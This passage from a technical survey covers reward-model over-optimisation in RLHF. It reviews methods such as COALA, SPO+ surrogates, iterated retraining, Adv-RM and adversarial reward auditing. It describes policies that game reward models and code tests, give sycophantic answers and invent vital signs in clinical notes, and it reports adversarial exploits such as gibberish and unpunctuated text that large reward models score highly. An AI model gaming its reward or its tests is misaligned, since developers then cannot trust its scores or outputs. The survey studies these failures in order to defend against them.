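Feng and Pilanci apply this approach to human preferences in COALA, published in May 2026. The language model stays frozen throughout and only supplies features. ADMM first trains both layers of a small network, or head, on top of those features, using squared error. COALA then freezes the head's first layer and retrains its last layer by minimising

log(1 + exp(γ − β y θ·z)),

where z is the output of the hidden layer, θ contains the last layer's weights, y is the preference label, β scales the score, and γ sets a target margin. This is logistic regression, so it is convex in θ.

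Feng and Pilanci prove that accelerated gradient descent reduces the excess loss in this second stage at a rate of 1/k², where k is the number of iterations, so ten times as many iterations make the bound a hundred times smaller. Their algorithm uses AdamW instead, which the theorem doesn't cover. The bound also depends on the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. If the head can classify every training example correctly, that distance is infinite, because larger weights always reduce the loss further. The optimum is also global only for the last layer, given a first layer trained with a different loss.

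COALA trains a scoring head, which is closer to a reward model than to a policy. Feng and Pilanci call the head a policy, but explain that its probability refers to which response wins a comparison, not to the text the language model generates. They still report win rates for generated answers, but don't explain in the main text how the head changes what the frozen model generates.

The experiments used six language models with 82 million to 8 billion parameters. COALA ran on a single RTX 4090 graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, while the other methods ran on an A100 with 40 gigabytes. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on the UltraFeedback dataset. GPT-4o judged the answers. The last column shows results from training on another dataset, EduFeedback.

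| Base model | COALA | DPO | Supervised training only | COALA's computation relative to DPO's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 20.8% | 17.7% | 6.2% | 17.0% |
| Dolphin-7B | 31.6% | 26.4% | 14.9% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 18.9% | 7.4% | 17.6% |

EduFeedback contains synthetic conversations between students and tutors. Its labels come from a rule that marks the tutor's first reply as better than a later one, not from human judgements. On this dataset, the 8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 40.9 per cent with COALA and 40.7 per cent with DPO. In a blind survey of 107 volunteers, COALA's answers on EduFeedback won 39.1 per cent of the time and DPO's won 28.8 per cent, with two other methods sharing the rest.

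These results concern training resources and answer quality. The main experiments did not measure over-optimisation, since they had no gold reward model and did not vary the optimisation pressure. The Bradley–Terry loss pushes reward margins up even on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, so the steadily rising margins that Feng and Pilanci present as a sign of stable training are weak evidence that the scores can withstand optimisation. The features are also frozen, so if they don't distinguish a padded answer from a thorough one, even the best possible head will score the two alike. Feng and Pilanci acknowledge that the approach may fail when the features lack the information needed to tell responses apart.

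### Convex surrogates for decision regret

Operations researchers face a similar problem when they predict costs and then choose the cheapest plan. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives an example with two routes, one that always costs 1 and one whose cost depends on conditions x. The line that best fits past costs puts the threshold for switching routes at x = 4, but the correct threshold is about 1. A line that fits the costs less well puts the threshold in the right place and leads to nearly optimal choices.

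Decision regret is the true cost of the chosen plan minus the cost of the best one. It is hard to minimise by gradient descent because a small change in predicted costs usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization*, describe a widely used surrogate objective, SPO+, short for "smart predict then optimize". Written for a policy that picks the response with the highest learned score r, when h is the true reward and y* the truly best response, it is

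SPO+ = max_y [2r(y) − h(y)] − [2r(y*) − h(y*)].

The maximum of linear functions is convex, so SPO+ is convex in the learned scores. It is also an upper bound on regret. If the policy picks ŷ, the maximum is at least 2r(ŷ) − h(ŷ), so SPO+ is at least h(y*) − h(ŷ) + 2[r(ŷ) − r(y*)]. The first difference is the regret, and the second can't be negative because the policy picks the response with the highest learned score.

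The next table varies c's learned score in the three-response example, with a and b scored correctly and no KL penalty.

| Learned score of c | Regret | SPO+ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Regret stays at 2 until c's score falls below b's, then drops to 0. SPO+ declines steadily, so gradient descent can minimise it. It reaches zero only when b's score exceeds c's by at least half their true difference, which provides a safety margin.

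A version for policies with a KL penalty takes only a few lines to derive. Let J_r(π) be the penalised value of a policy under reward r, and π_r the policy that maximises it. For the blended reward 2r − h, J_{2r−h} = 2J_r − J_h. Define the surrogate as

J_{2r−h}(π_{2r−h}) − J_{2r−h}(π_h) = (1/η) KL(π_h ‖ π_{2r−h}).

Replacing π_{2r−h} with π_r in the first term can only lower it, which leaves

2[J_r(π_r) − J_r(π_h)] + [J_h(π_h) − J_h(π_r)].

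The first bracket can't be negative and the second is the regret, so the surrogate is an upper bound on regret. It is also convex in r, because it equals (1/η) log Z, evaluated at the reward 2r − h, plus terms linear in r. For the faulty proxy at η = 2, the surrogate is 3.99 and the regret is 1.64. If c's score were 8 instead of 3, the slope of the regret with respect to that score would be 0.0008, while the surrogate's slope would be about 2. Gradient descent on the surrogate would therefore still correct a very large overestimate.

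In *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (August 2026), Tan, Mao and colleagues make SPO+ robust by adding a penalty of (γ/2)‖z‖² to the planner's problem, where z is the decision. With a suitable γ, this is equivalent to guarding against every error in the predicted costs up to a fixed size. Like the KL penalty, it makes the decision change smoothly with the predictions. Their surrogate remains a convex upper bound on the target loss, and they prove that minimising it leads to the best decisions if γ is at or below a computable threshold. Above that threshold they give no such guarantee, and training may settle on a suboptimal predictor however much data is used.

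They prove that when minimising the surrogate leads to the best decisions, the excess loss shrinks like N^(−1/4) for N examples, or like N^(−1/2) under an additional condition. At the first rate, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. In tests on transportation and investment problems, the method had the lowest or nearly the lowest decision loss, often with less accurate predictions than its competitors. Tan and colleagues also improve the surrogate's solution by gradient descent on the original loss. Mandi and colleagues are more sceptical of direct descent because they find that regret stays constant over large regions when the added penalty is small. They therefore recommend a surrogate even when the original loss is differentiable.

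SPO+ is not an established way to train reward models, although someone may have tried it. The main difficulty is that its formula requires the true value of every option. A planner can look up what each route cost yesterday, but annotators only say which of two responses they prefer. Liu also cautions that training for decisions helps most when the model can't represent the true costs, and that ordinary prediction may need less data when it can.

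The true values are available when a developer trains a small reward model to imitate a larger one, since the larger model can score every sampled response. SPO+ could then focus the small model's limited capacity on avoiding errors that would change the policy. The policy would still inherit any exploitable errors in the larger model's scores.

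## Retraining on the outputs an optimised policy produces

The methods so far mostly use comparisons collected before policy training begins, which rarely contain the responses that an optimised policy will favour. A developer can instead train a policy and pay for labels on the responses it produces.

In the three-response example at η = 2, half of the pairs sampled from the policy trained on the faulty proxy compare the overrated response c with another response, but only 2 per cent of pairs from the reference policy do. Labelling the same number of pairs therefore gives about 25 times as many comparisons that could expose the error.

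### Four rounds of fitting and optimising

Iterated training is a loop:

1. Fit a reward model to the available comparisons.
2. Optimise a policy against it.
3. Sample pairs of responses from that policy.
4. Collect labels on the pairs.
5. Refit the reward model and start again.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran this loop for four rounds in AlpacaFarm, which simulates RLHF with a model in place of the annotators. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled additional comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. The KL penalty was very weak, so policies could move 200 nats or more from the reference.

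The team compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Newest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; everything | Everything was best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward function | Newest model; mean or minimum of all rounds' models; averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models; the mean and minimum gained most from larger ones |
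| Starting policy | Reference policy; latest policy; a point between the last round's start and finish | The reference policy was the most reliable |

Over-optimisation declined over the rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero when KL exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high KL for every way of combining the comparisons, as long as the policy restarted from the reference policy.

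Keeping the comparisons from every round also increases the amount of training data, to 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round instead of 1,000. The version that kept only the newest round is therefore a cleaner test of which outputs to label. It used 1,000 comparisons in both the first and fourth rounds, and the fourth-round policy still did far better than the first-round policy.

Discarding old comparisons can bring back an error that retraining had corrected. In the three-response example, once retraining has corrected c's score, the policy produces c about 3 times in 10,000, so 1,000 new pairs would contain it less than once on average. A reward model refitted from scratch on those pairs alone could overrate c again.

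Restarting the policy matters because a better reward model may not fix a policy that has already over-optimised. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their mean gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs. Policies that started partway between the previous round's first and final policies improved steadily on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

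For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after four. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again once the policy had moved far enough from the labelled responses. Each round corrects the reward model on the kinds of responses the last policy produced, but the next policy can move beyond them. The small size of the reward models may also have contributed to the plateau, since larger ones did better throughout.

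New labels are expensive, so some methods try to keep the reward model up to date with the policy without them. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, feed the policy's hidden states into the reward model and update a small part of it at every training step. This raised length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 2.9 to 6.1 points. But each update treats the response with the highest current score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. If the reward model overrates c, the update will treat c as preferred. The policy's hidden states may contain useful information about preferences, but the procedure includes no outside judgement that could reveal the mistake.

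### Training a policy to find failures

Ordinary policy training exposes a reward model's errors only as it happens to run into them. Adv-RM, described by Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trains a separate policy to look for them. It uses two reward models, a target R₁ and a second model R₂, with scores on a common scale. For a response y to prompt x, the adversarial policy earns

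R₁(x, y) − λ R₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x),

and R₁(x, y) minus a large constant otherwise. The threshold T(x) is the target's average score for the reference policy's responses. With λ at 8 to 12, the policy looks mainly for responses that R₂ scores very low, provided the target still scores them above average.

The team then keeps only the responses that score above T(x) on the target and whose value of R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for reference responses. Each one becomes the rejected response in a new comparison, paired with a preferred reference response that the target scores above average. The team adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

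The team first tested the attack on 8-billion-parameter reward models, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. An attack was a strict success if the target scored the response above average and the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on 93 per cent of training prompts and all 128 test prompts. Simply over-optimising a policy succeeded on less than 3 per cent of either set, because its outputs were often good answers with minor quirks. Without the threshold on the target's score, Adv-RM never succeeded, and with λ = 1 it succeeded on 16 per cent of the training prompts.

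It also worked on large public reward models. Human judges confirmed that the attack succeeded in 79 per cent of cases for a 340-billion-parameter model, 83 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter one and all cases for a 27-billion-parameter one. The 340-billion model gave high scores to text without punctuation, the 70-billion model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 27-billion model to answers that only repeated the prompt. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all between models.

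The main benefit of retraining on these examples was that later policy training became more stable. With human preference data, policies stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as under an ordinary reward model. In the gold-model experiment, the best score rose only slightly. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench also hardly changed (84.0 per cent against 83.3), so most of the benefit would not have shown up on this benchmark. The two rounds tripled the computation, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the pairs' lack of variety.

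Nobody checks Adv-RM's new labels, which rest on the assumption that a response is bad if the two reward models disagree about it strongly enough. The gold-model experiment supports this assumption for extreme cases. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70 among adversarial responses but −0.05 among ordinary ones. An unusual but excellent answer that R₂ underrates would still enter the training data as a rejected response. Like ensembles, the method also misses any response that both models overrate.

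### Is retraining enough?

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, adversarial reward auditing (ARA), that addresses the errors both models share. ARA trains a policy called the Hacker to earn high scores from a fixed reward model. A classifier called the Auditor uses the reward model's last hidden state to estimate the probability A that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker's reward is the score plus a multiple of log A, so the Hacker gains by finding exploits that the Auditor misses.

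The Auditor learns from preferred responses in the original data and from suspicious Hacker outputs. An output is suspicious if it outscores the preferred response to the same prompt and its hidden state lies in a different direction from the one that separates the preferred response from the rejected one. The developer then trains an ordinary policy on the score multiplied by A^γ, where γ sets how strongly the Auditor reduces the reward. This works only for positive scores. Multiplying a score of −2 by 0.01 would raise it to −0.02, which would reward the suspected exploit. The developer therefore has to set a zero point first, because the Bradley–Terry loss does not fix one.

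Beigi and colleagues also used the Hacker's outputs to retrain the reward model in the usual way. The table shows the results for policies with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Sycophantic answers | Length in tokens | Gaming of code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO, Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
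| PPO, retrained on Hacker outputs | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| PPO, reward adjusted by Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Retraining on the Hacker's outputs removed roughly half to four-fifths of the deterioration caused by ordinary PPO. It did better than Adv-RM on all three measures, probably because the two models in Adv-RM learned the same biases from the same data. The Auditor removed even more of the deterioration, and the policy's answers remained about as helpful as under ordinary PPO. Beigi and colleagues conclude that retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. But their comparison covers only one round of retraining, and the AlpacaFarm results suggest that a second and third round would have helped.

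### Envelope sampling

With a small budget for expert labels, the choice of which responses to label matters even more. Dandapanthula and colleagues derive an answer from their coverage bound, in which regret depends on how well the labelled responses cover the policies between the trained one and the best one. Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so they guard against a whole set F of plausible rewards. Each reward f in F has an optimal policy π_f. If the labelled responses come from a distribution ρ, the worst-case coverage factor is

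C(ρ) = largest value of π_f(y)/ρ(y) over all f in F and all responses y.

For each response y, let π̄(y) be the highest probability that any of these policies gives it. The envelope distribution ρ* is π̄ divided by its sum Z over all responses, and it has the smallest possible worst-case coverage factor. For any ρ, C(ρ) is the maximum of π̄(y)/ρ(y). This maximum is at least the ratio's average under ρ, which is Z. Under ρ* the ratio equals Z for every response, so C(ρ*) equals this lower bound.

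To make this usable, the team assumes that the true reward and the recalibrated one both lie near the current judge j. Any plausible reward differs from j by an amount whose variance under π_j, the policy optimised against the judge, is at most M² and whose range is at most S. Writing s for π_j(y), they obtain

π̄(y) = s / (s + (1 − s) exp(−ησ)), where σ = min(M/√(s(1 − s)), S).

The formula needs only the response's probability under π_j, which a language model can compute.

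In the three-response example, take the faulty proxy as the judge, with η = 2, M = 2 and S = 4, just large enough for F to include the true reward.

| Source of labelled responses | P(a) | P(b) | P(c) | Worst-case coverage factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Policy trained on the faulty proxy | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 16 |
| Envelope | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3 |

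Samples from the optimised policy would include c but rarely a, which the judge might have scored too low. The envelope spreads the labels evenly here because F allows errors large enough that any of the three responses could be the best. With smaller M and S, the envelope would stay closer to the optimised policy.

To sample from the envelope, the developer first does a full training run against the current judge, then draws responses from the resulting policy and keeps each with probability π̄(y)/π_j(y) × e^(−ηS). When the cap S is the active limit, this probability equals 1/(1 + s(e^(ηS) − 1)), so the sampler mainly discards the most likely responses. This can waste many draws, and in the example it would keep only about one in 1,000. Alternatively, the developer can train a policy with a bonus for unlikely responses, an objective whose exact optimum is the envelope.

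The team also proves bounds on the number of labels needed to correct the judge. Suppose there is one good response and K bad ones, and the reference policy produces a bad response with total probability ε. The judge overrates all the bad responses equally, and each label corrects only the response it describes. If optimisation pressure is high enough, 2(K + 1) log(K/δ) labels from the envelope correct every error with probability at least 1 − δ. With up to (K/2ε) log(K/(8 log(1/δ))) labels from the reference policy, some errors remain with probability at least 1 − δ.

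With K = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 20,000 envelope labels are enough, while 186,000 labels from the reference policy are too few. No sampling distribution could succeed with 1,800 labels, so the number the envelope needs is within a constant factor of the minimum.

This comparison is with the reference policy, which is a weaker alternative than the optimised policy. In the same proof, the optimised policy gives each bad response a probability of at least 1/(2K), so labelling its plain samples would need no more labels than the envelope does. The envelope should help when the judge overrates different responses by different amounts. If two responses start out equally rare and the judge overrates one by 3 points more than the other, then at η = 2 that one becomes about 400 times as common, and the smaller error rarely appears in the samples until the larger one is fixed. Dandapanthula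 and colleagues report that the reweighting was necessary in such cases.

The larger experiment used a judge with a written rubric, not a learned reward model. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and an 8-billion-parameter judge scored the notes for completeness. Because the judge rewarded recorded vital signs, it overrated notes with invented ones. A stronger language model stood in for physicians and labelled eight notes, and another model used the labels to rewrite the judge's rubric. The table shows the results after 128 training updates, averaged over three runs.

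| Notes used to revise the judge | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy, for comparison | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Eight from the reference policy | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Eight from the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Eight well-chosen labels prevented the damage, though quality barely rose above its starting point. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the envelope's reweighting, because the team aimed to keep 80 per cent of the draws. At that rate, reweighting can change the chance of any kind of note under the optimised policy by at most 20 percentage points. Most of the benefit probably came from labelling that policy's outputs at all.

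The team's trivia task, in which the judge favours the user's mistaken answer, isolates the effect of sampling. The optimised policy still gave the wrong answer more than 33 per cent of the time after 256 labels on outputs from the reference policy, but only 2.1 per cent of the time after 256 labels on outputs from the envelope. The original model's rate was 3.1 per cent. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the reference policy.

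The guarantee depends on the true reward being close to the current judge, which the team admits usually can't be verified. They suggest setting M close to the typical difference between judge and expert on the optimised policy's outputs, but this measures the error only on responses the policy already produces. If the judge is badly wrong about other responses, the true reward may lie outside F, in which case the bound on coverage no longer applies. The labels may still be useful.

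### When the policy shapes its own reward model

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that repeated retraining can fail because the policy generates the outputs that the next reward model learns from. Ordinary policy training treats the reward model as fixed and shifts the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Retraining then corrects the error, but by that time the policy may have moved to other outputs with unreliable scores. They call the resulting decline alignment collapse.

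They compare this with a policy that anticipates the refit. Its gradient has an extra term for the effect of its outputs on the reward model's parameters, which amounts to replacing the score r(y) with

r(y) − g · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(y).

Here ∇ℓ(y) is the gradient of the reward model's loss on response y, H is the matrix of second derivatives of its total loss, and g is the average gradient of the score over the policy's responses. Producing an overrated response would cause the next reward model to score it lower, so the extra term tends to discourage the policy from producing it.

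A policy that more fully accounts for how the reward model will be refitted can be better aligned, even though it still maximises a learned score. A special case shows why. Suppose annotators give numerical ratings and the reward model fits them by least squares, with a free constant and no regularisation. Its average error on its training data is then zero. If those data come from the policy itself, the average score after refitting equals the average true reward, so a policy that fully accounted for the refit would be maximising true reward. This argument doesn't carry over directly to pairwise comparisons, where adding a constant to every score doesn't affect the fit.

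The proposed correction, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an approximation of the missing term to the policy's objective. Treating H as the identity matrix and considering only a response's effect on its own score gives

−(r(y) − h(y)) ‖∇r(y)‖²,

where h is the true reward and ∇r(y) is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters. Since h is unknown, a practical version uses the change in a response's score between the last two reward models. If retraining has just lowered the score, the correction lowers it further. For pairwise comparisons, the team estimates the error from the change in margin instead.

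Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter policy over 500 rounds, with another language model supplying the preference labels. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, one version won 63.2 per cent of decided comparisons against the standard loop. But that version could consult the labelling model's preferences when choosing responses, an advantage the standard loop lacked. The practical version won 54.6 per cent, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. Their one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.029, and a two-sided test would narrowly miss the usual 5 per cent threshold.

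The risk of collapse seems to depend on how the developer runs the loop. In small simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, and using a larger reward model improved the standard loop considerably. One of these simulations also kept only the 50 most recent examples. The AlpacaFarm loops that kept every comparison and restarted the policy each round improved instead of collapsing, at least over four rounds. These precautions are simpler than the proposed correction, and nobody has shown that the correction adds much once they are in place.

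### Exploits that nobody notices

Every round of repair depends on a person or a model recognising that an output is bad. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, part of the research agenda for the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, raises the concern that developers who keep fixing the exploits they catch will leave the ones that are harder to catch. It lists this among new questions on which the institute knows of no prior work, and asks whether the resulting models will develop increasingly complex exploits. Its example is coding tasks, where developers repair environments that models have learned to cheat, but the same reasoning applies to a learned reward model.

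A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer 98 per cent of the time and each of two exploits 1 per cent of the time. The reward model scores the good answer at 1 and both exploits at 3, although each exploit is truly worth −1. Annotators recognise only the first exploit. At η = 2:

| | Good answer | Noticed exploit | Unnoticed exploit | Expected true reward |
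|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 47% | 26% | 26% | −0.05 |
| After correcting the noticed exploit | 64% | 0.01% | 36% | 0.28 |

Retraining is worthwhile in this example because it raises true reward. It nearly eliminates the exploits the developer can see, but the one the developer can't see becomes more common. If annotators preferred that exploit to the good answer, the reward model would still score it highly after further rounds of labelling.

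Gold-model experiments can't reveal this problem, because their labels are correct by definition. The AlpacaFarm results therefore show how well retraining corrects errors the labeller can recognise.

Repairs may generalise to exploits they did not target. Beigi and colleagues trained their Auditor on a single kind of exploit and then used it against others. An Auditor trained only on excessive length reduced sycophancy from 72.4 to 42.1 per cent, and one trained only on sycophancy reduced the gaming of code tests from 61.3 to 48.2 per cent. Fixing known exploits can therefore suppress some that nobody was looking for, although much of the gaming remained. Exploits also generalised, as a Hacker trained only to game code tests gave sycophantic answers 58.7 per cent of the time, up from 36.2, without being rewarded for them.

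Another option is to label more carefully, even if that yields far fewer labels. For example, a reader has to check a clinical note against the transcript to tell whether it invents a blood pressure reading. In the envelope experiment, eight such checks were enough. This works when an expert with more time would catch the fault. UK AISI is also concerned with outputs too complex for any human supervisor to evaluate accurately, and choosing better samples doesn't help with those.

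UK AISI suggests studying the question with deliberately flawed benchmarks, among other tools. A researcher could plant exploits that range from obvious to nearly invisible, run several rounds of repair with ordinary annotators, and record which exploits remain and how often the final policy uses them.

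## What can be proved about neural reward models

Many of the methods so far come with a theorem, but most of the theorems concern linear reward models or reward functions with a separate score for every response. Developers use fine-tuned language models instead. How much of the theory carries over depends on which of four claims a theorem makes:

1. The optimiser converges, so further training hardly changes the reward model.
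2. The optimiser reaches a global minimum of the training loss.
3. The fitted reward is close to the true reward, on some stated distribution of prompts and responses.
4. The policy trained on the fitted reward has low regret.

### A perfect fit and a bad policy

The three responses a, b and c from the earlier example have true rewards of 0, 1 and −1 and reference probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Suppose that a cites no sources, b cites one, and c cites three invented ones. The reward model has a single weight w and scores each response at w times its number of citations. Annotators never label c, but they compare a with b many times and prefer b in 73 per cent of cases.

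The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in w, and gradient descent converges to its only minimum, w = 1. No neural network could fit these comparisons better, and the gap between a and b is exactly right. But c scores 3, so the learned reward is identical to the earlier faulty proxy and leads to the same bad policy, with an expected true reward of −0.05 at η = 2. Stopping training halfway, at w = 0.5, would have given 0.56.

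A reward that fits the same data better can lead to a worse policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a case in which a separate reward model has a strictly higher likelihood than any reward that DPO can represent, yet DPO's policy earns more true reward. It also gives a case with the opposite result.

### Linear rewards with bounded weights

The strongest convergence results are for linear rewards, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y). Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, assume that every feature vector φ has length at most 1. They also keep the length of w at or below a bound F by projecting w back into that range after each gradient step. Their proof uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which PARL assumes for policies. For a loss L with lowest value L*, it requires

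½ ‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ C (L(w) − L*)

for some constant C above zero. If the curvature of the loss is at most M, a step of size 1/M lowers it by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2M). Each step therefore multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − C/M. Optimisation researchers call this linear convergence.

The bound F is essential because it keeps every margin between −2F and 2F, where the loss still has some curvature. Without it, the margin of a pair compared only once grows without limit, and the loss falls only as 1/t.

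That curvature can be tiny. In the version that Nika and colleagues give, C/M shrinks roughly like exp(−8F)/n for n comparisons, so adding 1 to F multiplies the guaranteed number of steps by about 3,000. Their proof of the constant has a gap. It keeps the gradient above a positive limit for all permitted weights, which can't be right at a minimum inside the permitted region, where the gradient is zero. If the comparisons vary in every feature direction, a standard argument still gives linear convergence. The number of steps is then proportional to

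¼ (e^F + e^(−F))²

times a factor that depends only on the features in the data. This expression is 2.4 at F = 1, about 5,500 at F = 5 and about 120 million at F = 10, so the growth is still exponential.

The theorem measures the distance to the best weights only in directions in which the compared responses differ. If c had a feature that no other response had, and c appeared in no comparison, the theorem would still hold even though gradient descent would never fit that feature's weight to any evidence.

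Nika and colleagues also bound regret, assuming that both the reward model and the policy are exact optima. Apart from a term due to the KL penalty, and for d features, the bound is of order

Λ × (e^F + e^(−F))² × √(d/n),

where Λ is large if the comparisons barely cover some feature direction. Raising F from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons needed for a given bound by about 5 million. If the comparisons miss a direction altogether, the full bound stays at the order of F, however many there are. When the true reward isn't linear, the bound gains a further term of 2ε, where ε is the largest error of a linear approximation over all prompts and responses. More data cannot reduce that term.

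### What replaces linear convergence in deep networks

For a general non-convex loss, the usual guarantee is that gradient descent reaches an approximate stationary point. If the curvature never exceeds M, each step of size 1/M lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2M). The Bradley–Terry loss starts at log 2 when all scores are equal and cannot fall below zero, so at least one of the first T squared gradient norms is at most 2M log 2 / T. A small gradient does not guarantee a good reward model. The earlier example of a network whose margin was the product of two weights had a stationary point at zero, with the same loss as random guessing. ReLU networks also have kinks, so the curvature assumption is only an approximation for them.

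Proofs that deep networks reach a global minimum usually assume enormous width. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) do not study optimisation in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, and refer readers to a 2019 convergence theory by Allen-Zhu, Li and Song. In such theories, training starts from random weights, and the layers are so wide that gradient descent can fit every example while barely changing each weight. The network then behaves almost like a linear model, and an argument similar to the PL one applies.

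The required width grows as a power of the number of training examples. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the final representation of a response in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 dimensions. Even if the width only had to equal the number of comparisons, a dataset of 80,000 comparisons would require a network about 20 times as wide as that.

The assumptions also leave out much of how developers train reward models. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and is partly meant to change the features, which barely change in the wide-network theories. Developers typically use AdamW on small batches and stop after one or two passes over the data.

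A global minimum may not be desirable. If a network can fit every label, the margins again grow without limit and no finite minimum exists. Such a network would also learn every wrong label. The convex reformulation behind COALA avoids the width problem, but only for a small head on frozen features.

### How close the fitted reward is to the true one

In their statistical analysis, Luo and colleagues assume that training has found the network with the highest likelihood in its class, and ask how far its scores are from the true reward. The networks are fully connected, with ReLU units. Each prompt has the same finite set of possible responses, and both the true and the fitted rewards add up to zero across that set, which fixes the otherwise free additive constant.

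Their error E is the squared difference between fitted and true reward, summed over all the responses and averaged over prompts from the training distribution. With N comparisons it shrinks, up to constants and logarithms, like

N^(−s/(d + 2s)),

where d is the dimension of the network's input and s is the smoothness of the true reward. At s = 1, the reward changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. At s = 2, its slopes obey the same kind of limit. A smoother reward is easier to learn because one example reveals more about its neighbours. A higher dimension makes learning harder because each example has fewer close neighbours.

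With d = 10 and s = 2, the rate is N^(−1/7), so halving the bound takes 128 times as many comparisons. If the input were the 4,096 features of the Llama model, halving the bound would take about 10^617 times as many. Greater smoothness improves the rate but also raises the constant, which contains d to a power that grows with s. Real inputs may lie near a surface of much lower dimension, which would help, but the theorem doesn't assume this.

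The theorem also includes formulas for network size. For 16,384 comparisons with d = 10 and s = 2, they give about 48,000 layers, each about a million units wide. Luo and colleagues ran simulations with the same number of comparisons and a ten-dimensional prompt, using 3 to 13 layers and widths from 4 to 4,096. Regret fell and then rose as the networks grew, and a broad range of sizes came close to the minimum. The theorem therefore supports the idea of a trade-off between flexibility and noise, but its formulas don't help in choosing a network size.

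Because the error covers every response, the theorem requires comparisons that connect all of them. A number κ measures how well they are connected, and the bound is proportional to 1/κ. With k possible responses, κ can be at most 2/(k − 1), which annotators achieve by comparing every pair equally often. For three responses the maximum is 1. If the pairs came from the reference policy in the running example, κ would be about 0.06, because so few pairs contain c, and the bound would be 17 times as large as at the maximum. A language model has so many possible responses that κ would be zero for any real dataset. The theorem doesn't cover responses missing from the comparisons, which are a risk in practice. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that top-ranked reward models can score meaningless text above good answers.

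### Clear preferences and regret

The next step is from reward error to regret. The policy here always picks the response with the highest score, with no KL penalty. Luo and colleagues prove that its regret is at most a constant times E^(1/3). They improve this under a margin condition, which limits how often the best response is nearly tied with another. For every t, the share of prompts on which the best response beats a given alternative with probability ½ + t or less must be at most

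c t^(α/(1 − α)),

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5 the permitted share is proportional to t, and at α = 0.8 it is proportional to t⁴, so near-ties are rare. The regret bound becomes a constant times E^(1/(3 − 2α)).

A direct argument gives stronger bounds and needs no margin condition. If the policy picks the wrong response, that response's fitted score must be at least as high as the best response's. The true reward lost is therefore at most the difference between the two responses' errors. Averaging over prompts gives regret of at most √(2E).

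To add the condition, we choose a threshold t on the reward lost at a prompt. Losses below t occur only on prompts with a near-tie, so they contribute at most a constant times t^(1/(1 − α)). Losses above t contribute at most 2E/t. Choosing t to balance these two bounds gives a total bound proportional to E^(1/(2 − α)).

The table shows how many times as much data it takes to halve each regret bound when d = 10 and s = 2.

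| Margin condition | Bound from Luo and colleagues | Direct argument |
|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0) | 2.1 million | 16,384 |
| Moderate (α = 0.5) | 16,384 | 1,448 |
| No near-ties (α close to 1) | 128 | 128 |

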